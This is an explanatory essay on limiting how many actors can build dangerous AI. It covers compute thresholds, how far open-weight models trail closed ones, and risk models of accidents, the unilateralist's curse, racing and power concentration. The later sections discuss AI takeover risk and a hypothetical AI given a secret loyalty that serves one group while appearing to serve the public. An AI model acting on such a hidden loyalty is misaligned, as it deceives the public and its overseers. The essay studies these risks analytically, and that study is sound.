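# Reducing the number of actors able to build dangerous AI systems: strategies and feasibility

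## What does it mean to limit who can build dangerous AI, and who can build it now?

Some proposals for managing the risk from advanced artificial intelligence aim to limit how many companies, states and other groups can build dangerous AI systems. Policy writers call this nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control for keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more actors. Governments could restrict chip sales, license developers or require them to guard their finished models, and companies could do some of this voluntarily. How much a limit could achieve depends on what it restricts and how many actors have already got past it.

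An actor is any company, state, group or person that could build or obtain an AI system and decide what to do with it. A dangerous system is one that could cause mass harm, either because someone misuses it or because it acts against its developers' intentions. A system that could help build a dangerous one also counts, so the definition may include a model that is of no use to a terrorist but can do the research that leads to a more harmful model. The definition sets no threshold for capability, and people disagree about where the threshold should be. Depending on where it is set, the number of actors able to build a dangerous system today ranges from a handful to a great many.

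### Building, holding, running and using a model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. In the first stage of training, a computer repeatedly shows the model a stretch of text, measures how far its prediction was from what followed, and adjusts the weights slightly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the developer Anthropic, describes a second stage, reinforcement learning, that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference.

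Training and inference both use compute, or processing power. Researchers measure the compute used in a training run by its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. In Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, this total includes both the first stage of training and later tuning. As a rough example, 25,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, would together perform 10¹⁹ operations a second if the training run used 40 per cent of their capacity. They would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a number that appears in several laws, in a little under four months.

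Building a system means training it, while holding it means having a copy of its weights. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fit on a single external hard drive. But running a model of that size takes a rack of specialised hardware, because the chips must keep the weights in fast memory. Most people only use models, by sending requests over the internet to a copy that a company runs.

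Developers often grant one of these without the others. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that Moonshot opened its newer model to paying users on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. For twelve days the public could use the model but not download it. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, at first let only selected security partners use GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills, and only in controlled environments (Axios, 2026, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*). By the autumn GLM-5.3 was open-weight, meaning anyone could download, run and modify its weights.

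Limiting one activity therefore does not necessarily limit the others. Export controls on chips make it harder to build a large model and to run one for millions of users, but they don't stop anyone from sending a model's weights abroad. Keeping the weights secret stops outsiders from having their own copy, but every paying customer can still use the model. Screening customers works only as long as the company has the only copy.

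### What a builder needs, and how a newcomer can do without it

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) divides the inputs to AI into data, algorithms and compute, and argues that compute has kept the number of frontier developers (those training models at or near the highest capability reached so far) small. More compute has reliably produced better models, but it is expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), a single AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and demand still exceeds supply. At that price, the 25,000 chips in the example above would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to buy. The chips also need electricity, and Kembery cites an estimate that a hundredfold increase in compute would take as much power as the Hoover Dam supplies.

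Few organisations can match the sums now being committed to AI hardware. Shilov (2026), in *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*, attributes $811 billion of those commitments to Google alone. These sums overstate the cost of entry, though, because the hardware is also used to serve customers and run experiments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, at a few tens of millions of dollars.

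Researchers and algorithms are harder to count than chips and may matter more than they used to. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms, not just from more compute. Such ideas spread through published papers and people who change jobs.

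An actor that trains its own model from scratch needs all of these inputs. One that downloads an open-weight model needs only enough hardware to run it, and can then train it further for a particular purpose at a small fraction of the original cost. Axios reported that Chinese developers were already tuning their open-weight models for cybersecurity work, and that researchers at the firm Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An actor that steals a model's weights is in the same position as a downloader, except that the stolen model may be the most advanced in the world rather than one some months behind it.

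Distillation is a less complete shortcut. A developer sends a large number of requests to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, which transfers some of the stronger model's ability at lower cost. A company that sells access to its model therefore cannot fully prevent customers from using it to build their own. The developer still needs chips, a capable model to start from, and people who know how to train it.

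The extent to which Chinese developers rely on distillation is disputed. American security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI all acted publicly against the practice in the late summer and autumn of 2026. According to 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, Moonshot responded that Kimi K3's advance came from original work on the model's architecture. 佘 adds that Moonshot improved on K3 after the American companies had tightened their defences, which is hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese progress depends on copying alone. Copying may still have played a part, because Moonshot could have collected answers before the defences were tightened, and its own denial is not independent evidence.

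### The field in December 2026

A few American companies build the most capable AI models, and they do not release the weights. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported scores of 169 for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 166 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. In a review of the previous year's models, Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, put the number of substantive closed providers at four and described the open-weight market as far more crowded.

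Companies in several countries now develop open-weight models. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reviews ten new designs from January and February. Their makers include MiniMax and Ant Group in China, the American start-up Arcee AI and Canada's Cohere, and a later update added India's Sarvam. Few of these models come near the frontier, but those few matter most here because anyone with the hardware can use their capabilities.

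Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far the leading open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each one's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives similar average lags in general ability of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

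The gap between open-weight and closed models looks larger in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models. It scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of the index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the leading closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

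The two results are compatible. A model can be nearer the frontier in general ability than in hacking, and Epoch AI's comparison did not include Kimi K3.1 Pro, which leads Raschka's ranking, because Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The open-weight lag also grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on release and 93 days behind a month later. GLM-5.3 was out by mid-August, so about two months of its lag had built up since then. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, whereas Epoch AI also includes Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This hardly changes the cyber result, because GPT-5.5 passed GLM-5.3's score in the same month as Mythos Preview did.

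Government testers found a similar gap in cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found recent open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.3's predecessor significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Estimates of the lag also depend on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public questions and eight to ten on private ones. Developers who tune their models towards well-known tests would produce that pattern, so there is reason to suspect that the shorter estimates understate the lag. All of these estimates also leave out closed models that companies have built but not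 yet disclosed, so the real gap between the most advanced developer and the public is longer than any of these figures, by an amount that outsiders cannot measure.

Hardware is more concentrated than talent or published ideas. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. These figures show only where the compute is located. A data centre in Texas may belong to one company and do work for another, perhaps a foreign one, and many developers rent the compute they use. The purchase commitments that Shilov describes are better evidence of ownership, and they suggest that Google and Microsoft are the largest buyers. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* adds that Broadcom, which produces Google's own chips, shipped enough of them in the third quarter of 2026 to equal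 two million H100s.

Even a small share of this total is substantial. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that new capacity grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, a tenth of this year's additions equals what the whole world added in a year about two and a half years earlier. If China kept its 10 per cent share, it would have fewer chips than its American rivals but still more than enough to train models that were at the frontier quite recently.

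### How the count depends on where the danger line falls

Regulators have mostly set their thresholds in compute, which they can check before anyone knows what a model can do. European law sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶ (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). The fullest public list of models above the lower threshold, published by Epoch AI and dating from mid-2025, has 33 models from twelve developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection in the United States, ByteDance, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Huawei in China, Mistral in France, and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Only two models had estimates above 10²⁶, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI called the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. In an earlier count, Epoch AI found that 81 models had passed 10²³ FLOP by 2024.

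Twelve is almost certainly too low for the end of 2026. Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models at the time, and the list did not include Moonshot or Amazon, whose models now lead the open-weight rankings. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had the highest compute estimate, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the seven highest estimates were all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. About half of the notable models had no estimate, including many of the newest and best. When developers publish nothing, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from test scores, but in its own checks this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a compute threshold.

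Anthropic is not among the top seven, and McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Counting only models above that threshold could therefore miss much of the work of a leading developer. 凤凰网 reported that Anthropic has suggested since June that regulators use 10²⁵ FLOP instead. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called McCandlish's disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most", and guessed that a model on the level of its Fable series would still need at least 10²⁶.

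OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different measure, based partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but listed drawbacks. The measure does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it alone would not account for abilities that a developer adds then.

Defining dangerous AI by ability gives yet another answer, which depends on whether the threshold moves. A frontier target restricts whichever systems are the most advanced at the time, so the number of developers it covers stays small even as others improve. A fixed-capability target permanently restricts one level of ability, so the number it covers grows as more developers catch up. If that level were the general ability of Claude Fable 5.1, the target would cover the handful of closed developers that had reached it by the autumn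 of 2026, as well as Moonshot, which matched it in October and released its model's weights on 4 November.

Another possible threshold for dangerous AI is the ability to break into a major piece of software without human help. In a controlled experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. It failed against Chrome. If the Firefox result already counts as dangerous, the number of actors includes everyone who holds a copy of the downloadable model as well as the developers, and nobody knows how many holders there are.

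## Why would fewer developers mean less risk?

Each additional developer could raise the risk from AI in three ways. It could cause an accident. It judges for itself whether a risky step is worth taking, and a single wrong judgement may be enough to harm everyone. It also competes with other developers, which may push them to hurry. These arguments rest on different assumptions, so someone can reasonably accept one and reject another.

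### Repeated chances of an accident

Suppose that each developer independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe over some period. The chance that all n developers avoid catastrophe is then (1−p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1−(1−p)ⁿ. If p is 2 per cent, the total risk is about 10 per cent with five developers and 33 per cent with twenty. Nobody knows the real value of p, so these figures only illustrate how quickly a small risk adds up as the number of developers grows.

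The same arithmetic applies to governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable, and compares several powers doing this to Russian roulette. If each power accepted a 10 per cent risk, the total risk would be 19 per cent with two powers and 27 per cent with three.

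The argument's weak point is its assumption that accidents are independent. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, note that most leading language systems are adapted from a few underlying models and may inherit the same flaws. If a flaw in shared methods causes disaster at every developer or at none, adding developers does not raise the chance of disaster. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe when each developer's risk stays at 2 per cent but the proportion of it that comes from a shared flaw varies.

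| Part of each developer's risk that is shared | 1 developer | 5 developers | 20 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| Half | 2% | 6% | 19% |
| All | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Failures can also be correlated because the same problem is hard for everyone. Say there is a 20 per cent chance that advanced AI is hard to control, in which case each developer has a 10 per cent chance of disaster. In the other 80 per cent of cases it is easy to control and nobody fails. Each developer's overall risk is still 2 per cent. The total risk is 8 per cent with five developers and 18 per cent with twenty, and it cannot exceed 20 per cent however many there are.

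Correlation may also change how developers behave. Choi and colleagues model two firms that each decide whether to deploy an AI system immediately or test it first. The firm that deploys first gets a larger share of the market, but it takes customers from its rival only if the rival's system is safe enough to sell. The more alike the two systems are, the more likely it is that both are safe, and the more a firm gains by going first. Shared methods therefore reduce the number of separate chances for an accident but can make a premature launch more likely. In the model, however, when testing is imprecise and the systems are nearly identical, each firm may prefer to wait and learn from the other's launch. Both results assume that a firm can withdraw a system that turns out to be unsafe, which isn't possible once the system's weights are public.

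One problem with counting developers is that the risk comes from each attempt to train a risky model. A company that trains twenty risky models takes as many risks as twenty companies that train one each, unless it learns from one model to the next. By this argument, limiting the number of developers only helps if it leads to fewer risky attempts or more care over each one.

### The unilateralist's curse

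More actors can mean more harm even if all of them are careful and well-intentioned. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take some action alone, and each does so if they believe it would do more good than harm. Their judgements contain random errors, so a harmful action goes ahead if the most optimistic member wrongly believes it is beneficial. In a larger group, that member is likely to overestimate the action's value by more.

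A model's weights become public if even one developer publishes them. Suppose that publishing a certain model has a true value of −1 to the world, and that each developer's estimate equals the true value plus an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A developer publishes if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error greater than +1 and happens about 16 per cent of the time. If five developers are able to publish the model, the chance that at least one does is 58 per cent. With twenty, it is 97 per cent.

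The result depends heavily on how harmful the action is relative to the size of the errors. If the true value were −2, the chance would fall to 11 per cent with five developers and 37 per cent with twenty. At −3, it would be under 3 per cent even with twenty. The curse therefore matters most for decisions on which informed people disagree. The lower chances are not very reassuring for AI, because estimates of the danger vary so widely that even a very harmful release could look like a good idea to someone.

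Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Perhaps four governments knew how it worked, and they kept the mechanism secret until the late 1970s, when staff at the magazine *The Progressive* pieced it together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. People still disagree about whether they were wrong. Thomas Austin, a landowner, made a clearer mistake in 1859 when he brought a few European rabbits to Australia. Many other people could have done so before him, and it took only one who thought the rabbits would do little harm.

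Reducing the number of actors doesn't correct a bias that all of them share. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas acknowledge in an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), that if people are generally too optimistic, even one person may be likely to go ahead with a harmful action. If commercial interest raised every developer's estimate by 1 in the example above, a single developer would publish half the time. The model also treats each actor's information as independent. But developers who rely on the same safety tests will often make the same mistake, so there are fewer separate judgements than companies.

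Actors who know about the curse can also compensate for it. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the curse mainly affects those who don't adjust for it, though people treat it as a flaw that affects any group. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the right adjustment for a case in which actions are as likely to be good as bad. With four actors, each should go ahead only if its own estimate of the action's value is above 1. For an action with a true value of −1, this would cut the chance that any of the four acts from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. The loss is fairly small, since an action worth +1 would still go ahead 94 per cent of the time instead of almost always. But every actor has to apply the higher standard, know roughly how many others there are, and care about the common good. A company with investors and rivals may not meet the last condition.

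*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* rejects the idea that unilateral action is a problem at all. Bostrom and colleagues discuss an apparent counterexample to their own view, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong. They reply that successes may be easier to remember, or that people used to be so deferential that a push towards acting alone was useful. This is plausible but hard to test. For AI, the stronger answer is that a mistake could do far more harm with a catastrophic system than with a leaked document.

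The curse also works in reverse when everyone has to agree. If every party to a treaty must ratify it, the most pessimistic one can block a good agreement. Having many AI developers would therefore make it harder both to prevent a harmful action by any of them and to secure an agreement that needs them all. Scientists have sometimes secured such agreements. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and the pause held until they settled on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February.

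### Racing

The discussion so far has assumed that each developer takes a fixed amount of care. According to the racing argument, competition reduces it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as planned with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1−s.

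A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1−e, where e is the level of enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum ability, µ, determines how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. Giving up all precautions adds one point to a team's score. If µ is 1, the weakest possible team could match the strongest by doing so, but if µ is 5, it would remain far behind.

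The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In one case, teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally safe rival, so its expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut makes disaster more likely by ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), and teams choose complete safety if this value is 1 or more. A larger n lowers s because each team is less likely to have won anyway, which reduces its expected loss from cutting safety.

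Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster when enmity is 0.5, calculated from their formulas.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1.3% |
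| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger, but five teams are safer than two when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With enmity at 0.5, five teams are safer once µ, the importance of capability, exceeds about 3.8. When capabilities are public, the leading team bases its level of safety on the size of its lead, so more teams usually mean a smaller lead and less safety. AI developers can see each other's test scores, which puts them closer to the public case, although they also have undisclosed models.

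*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, points out two extreme assumptions in the model: that the slightest lead guarantees victory and that only the winner can cause a disaster. It relaxes both in a model with two competitors. If luck plays a larger part in who wins, competitors gain less by cutting corners and the race is generally safer. If the loser's system can also cause harm, the race is more dangerous, because the loser is usually the weaker competitor and has taken more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also found that people in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe over safe development when they fell behind. More developers would mean more of them behind the leader, though a simple game is only weak evidence of what a large company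 would do.

In most recent economic models, more competitors mean more danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual work. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Past a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another firm, so it may as well try to win.

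Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how the number of companies racing to build advanced AI affects the risk of catastrophe. The model starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The risk drops to 53 per cent with two companies and rises to 81 per cent with four or five. In this version, the number of companies affects the risk only by changing how fast they race. In a second version, each company also adds its own danger. Companies may then slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises from one company to five in every case Gan calculated.

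The percentages depend on an assumed 75 per cent, so the comparisons are more useful than the levels. Removing one of three competitors cuts the risk by 22 percentage points, but a rule that made all three go at the pace best for them jointly would cut it to 6 per cent. Making early arrival half as important to winning would cut it to 49 per cent, a slightly larger reduction than removing a competitor. If Gan is right, having fewer developers is a rather weak substitute for controlling how fast they go. It could still help if a small group is easier to bring under a common rule.

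Theorists disagree about whether fear of a shared catastrophe would slow the race without such a rule. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. In the two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the level of danger matters, and evenly matched firms cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown when it is low. If more danger makes restraint possible, developers might slow down voluntarily, but they would have to recognise the threat in time.

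### When unsafe AI is easier to build

*AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal, 2020) describes a scenario in which very many people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe version. This is more likely if safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI, if progress depends more on software than on computing power, and if organisations can't keep their software secret. It would also be more likely if individuals could soon afford much more computing power and unsafe AGI needed only a simple extension of known techniques. All three arguments for fewer developers would then apply to thousands of actors at once.

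Bergal based this on the machine learning of the time, when small teams could reproduce a large organisation's results with far fewer resources. Open-weight models in 2026 still follow closed ones after only a short lag, but almost no one can afford to train a leading model from scratch. The scenario therefore looks more likely to come about through many actors copying and modifying existing systems than through thousands inventing their own.

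In a related scenario that Bergal mentions, someone builds safe AGI first, but it can't protect people from the unsafe systems that soon follow. Solving alignment, the problem of making an AI system act as its developer intends, would then not be enough, because a second developer might not know the solution or might skip it to save time. A developer might also apply the solution successfully and use the system to do harm, which Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call the bad principal problem.

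Partial progress on alignment could even make things worse. A developer bears only some of the harm its system might cause, so it may be willing to deploy a system that is still too dangerous for everyone else. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley, where alignment has improved enough to make deployment worthwhile for the company but not for society. They recommend licensing, along with limits on how many actors can deploy high-risk systems on their own, for example by protecting model weights from theft.

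The most pessimistic version of this argument assumes that alignment works. Several people or governments each control an obedient AI that can improve itself, and whoever attacks first is likely to win. Each then has a reason to attack before someone else does, and the danger grows with every new owner. But if attacking first is so effective, the first owner could stop anyone else from building such a system. If it isn't, later owners are less of a threat. The argument is strongest between these extremes, where the first owner could stop the others only with force it is unwilling to use, so it waits while their number grows.

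### What extra developers might contribute

The arguments for fewer developers are mainly about the danger each newcomer adds. But a newcomer could also make the others safer by setting an example they follow, finding a solution they missed, or building systems that keep theirs in check.

A race to the top occurs when competition or example leads companies to raise their safety standards. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, rivals in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues respond to a firm's credible commitment to safety by slowing down too. A cautious, publicly funded developer could have a similar effect, so adding the right developer might reduce the risk. Gan is less hopeful, arguing that rivals slow down when the commercial prize is large compared with what each company would have without it, but speed up when it is small. Gan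 also finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all.

There is little real-world evidence to decide between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but little is known about how well these work in the long term. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. As Gan points out, the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast its signatories develop AI. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggested a stronger arrangement in which developers would jointly own an insurance company and police one another through it. That would give each developer a financial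 reason to care about the others' accidents.

Having more developers also means more attempts to solve the safety problem. If each of five developers had an independent 20 per cent chance of finding a reliable method of alignment, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 67 per cent. But for everyone to benefit, the successful developer would have to share the method and the others would have to use it, and competition gives companies reasons not to do either.

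Diversity among AI systems can also either reduce or increase risk. Choi and colleagues warn that if many banks and hospitals depend on a few systems, a single bug could disrupt all of them at once. More diverse systems are less likely to fail together, but the chance that at least one fails is higher, as the table of shared risks shows. Diversity therefore helps when society can survive the failure of one system, but hurts when one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

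Openness could in theory end the race without reducing the number of developers. In Gan's model, if every company published its discoveries about AI capabilities immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. This is nearly the opposite of keeping dangerous knowledge among a few actors. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out, can read what they publish. The model also leaves out people who would use the discoveries to cause harm deliberately.

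The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein challenge the case for limiting the number of developers most directly, arguing that many powerful AI systems would probably be safer than one. Suppose that each superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than any human, has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. If a single system takes control, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If there are very many, about a tenth of them will share human values, and they may be able to protect people by forming alliances with others. Even with twenty systems, the chance that at least one shares human values is 88 per cent.

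By the logic of repeated chances, the same twenty systems would almost certainly lead to disaster, because at least one of them would almost surely be hostile. The conclusions differ because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think friendly systems could restrain hostile ones, whereas in the repeated-chances formula a single failure is final. They accept that a world of many powerful systems could end in lasting conflict, with humans as civilian casualties, and that if such conflict were likely enough, it might be safer to gamble on a single system. They also compare that world with one controlled by a single AI, which is a much more extreme case than reducing twenty developers to five.

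## How few is too few?

The main drawback of limiting the number of AI developers is that those who remain gain power over everyone else. The risk from accidents and racing may keep falling as the number drops from twenty to five to one. But a single developer would have no competitor able to match it, expose its mistakes or offer customers an alternative.

People in the industry already talk about such an outcome. In October 2026, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. He seemed to prefer an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). In the second proposal, the leading companies would merge or do their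 research through one international consortium. In the third, which Altman called terrible, one company would build AI that improves itself, then use its new wealth to cut off everyone else's supply of chips. Both the merger and the takeover would leave only one place able to build the best AI, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 pointed out in *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026).

### One Western project or several

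Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how racing, security and the concentration of power would change if the United States merged its AGI projects or shut down all but the leading one. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

A single project would have no Western competitors to race against. Forethought expects this to help less than it might seem, because teams within one project can also compete, and because regulation could slow several separate companies. Separate companies might also push each other to raise standards, for example by looking for flaws in each other's systems. The benefit of a merger therefore depends on how well governments could regulate separate companies, and Forethought accepts that good regulation is hard in such a young field.

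The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling compute could extend the American lead, which would leave more room to slow down at the most dangerous stage. If three companies with equal compute merged, the new project would have three times as much as each had before. At the growth rate of about 2.5 times a year that Epoch AI estimates, each company would need about 14 months to reach that level alone. But China might merge its own projects, try harder to steal American models or blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A merged project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to pause even with a large lead.

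Merging projects would give thieves fewer targets, and the government could help defend the one that remained. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. Forethought replies that the government could protect several companies too, and that a single project would attract more serious attacks. If each of five companies had an independent 10 per cent chance of losing its weights, there would be a 41 per cent chance of at least one theft. A single project would then be safer unless the extra attention made a theft from it more than four times as likely as a theft from any given company. This calculation somewhat overstates the danger of having five companies, because the one with the weakest security may not have the most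 dangerous model.

Forethought worries most about concentrated power. A project without competitors would have less reason to sell its best systems cheaply, or at all. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice wrongdoing. The project would probably work more closely with the US government, making each less able to check the other.

These changes could make a coup easier. Someone trying to seize power normally needs the help of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. A person who controlled the only advanced AI might need far fewer of them. That person could also give the AI a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve the public but followed one group's instructions when it mattered. Rival developers would be well placed to detect this, but a single project has no rivals. But the spread of powerful AI could also help plotters. If many groups had AI that could disable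 a country's communications, a coup would need fewer participants even without a monopoly.

Forethought concludes that centralising is probably net bad, but with great uncertainty. Much depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the chance at under 10 per cent, which is lower than many others' estimates. Suppose a merger would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth but add 3 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship. If the takeover risk starts at 10 per cent, the merger removes 2 points of risk and adds 3, but if it starts at 50 per cent, the merger removes 10 points and still adds only 3. People who agree about a merger's effects could therefore disagree about whether it is worthwhile, because they start from different estimates of the takeover risk.

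Some critics say Forethought overlooks the biggest benefit of merging projects, which is that it would greatly slow AI progress and leave more time for safety research. They cite nuclear fusion, where many groups explored different designs in the 1960s until funders concentrated on one and progress slowed. They argue that the Manhattan Project is not a counterexample, because hardly anyone in the West had been working on an atomic bomb before it began. But fusion may have become centralised because it was difficult and expensive, so it is weak evidence that centralising causes delay. AI developers also already have methods that work, and pooled compute would let them scale up those methods immediately. A merger could therefore speed up the next few models and only later slow the search for new ideas, which would be too late if those models were already dangerous.

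### Whether the field will shrink anyway

Some supporters of a single project think it is inevitable and want to design it well while there is time, but Forethought is not convinced that it is inevitable. Rising training costs favour fewer developers, but not necessarily just one. If the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two developers can split the market and both make a profit. Governments can also get involved through contracts and partnerships without taking over.

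In 2026, mergers changed who owned the leading developers more than how many there were. Elon Musk merged the AI company xAI with the rocket company SpaceX in February. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion and presented the deal as a way to strengthen a developer with mixed results. The new company later leased a large computing cluster, Colossus 1, to its competitor Anthropic. When few people own the necessary hardware, one owner's impression can affect who gets to compete. Tesla North's *Elon Musk Merges xAI Into SpaceX to Create New 'SpaceXAI' Brand* (2026) reports that Musk was comfortable with the lease after meeting senior Anthropic staff because "No one set off my evil detector".

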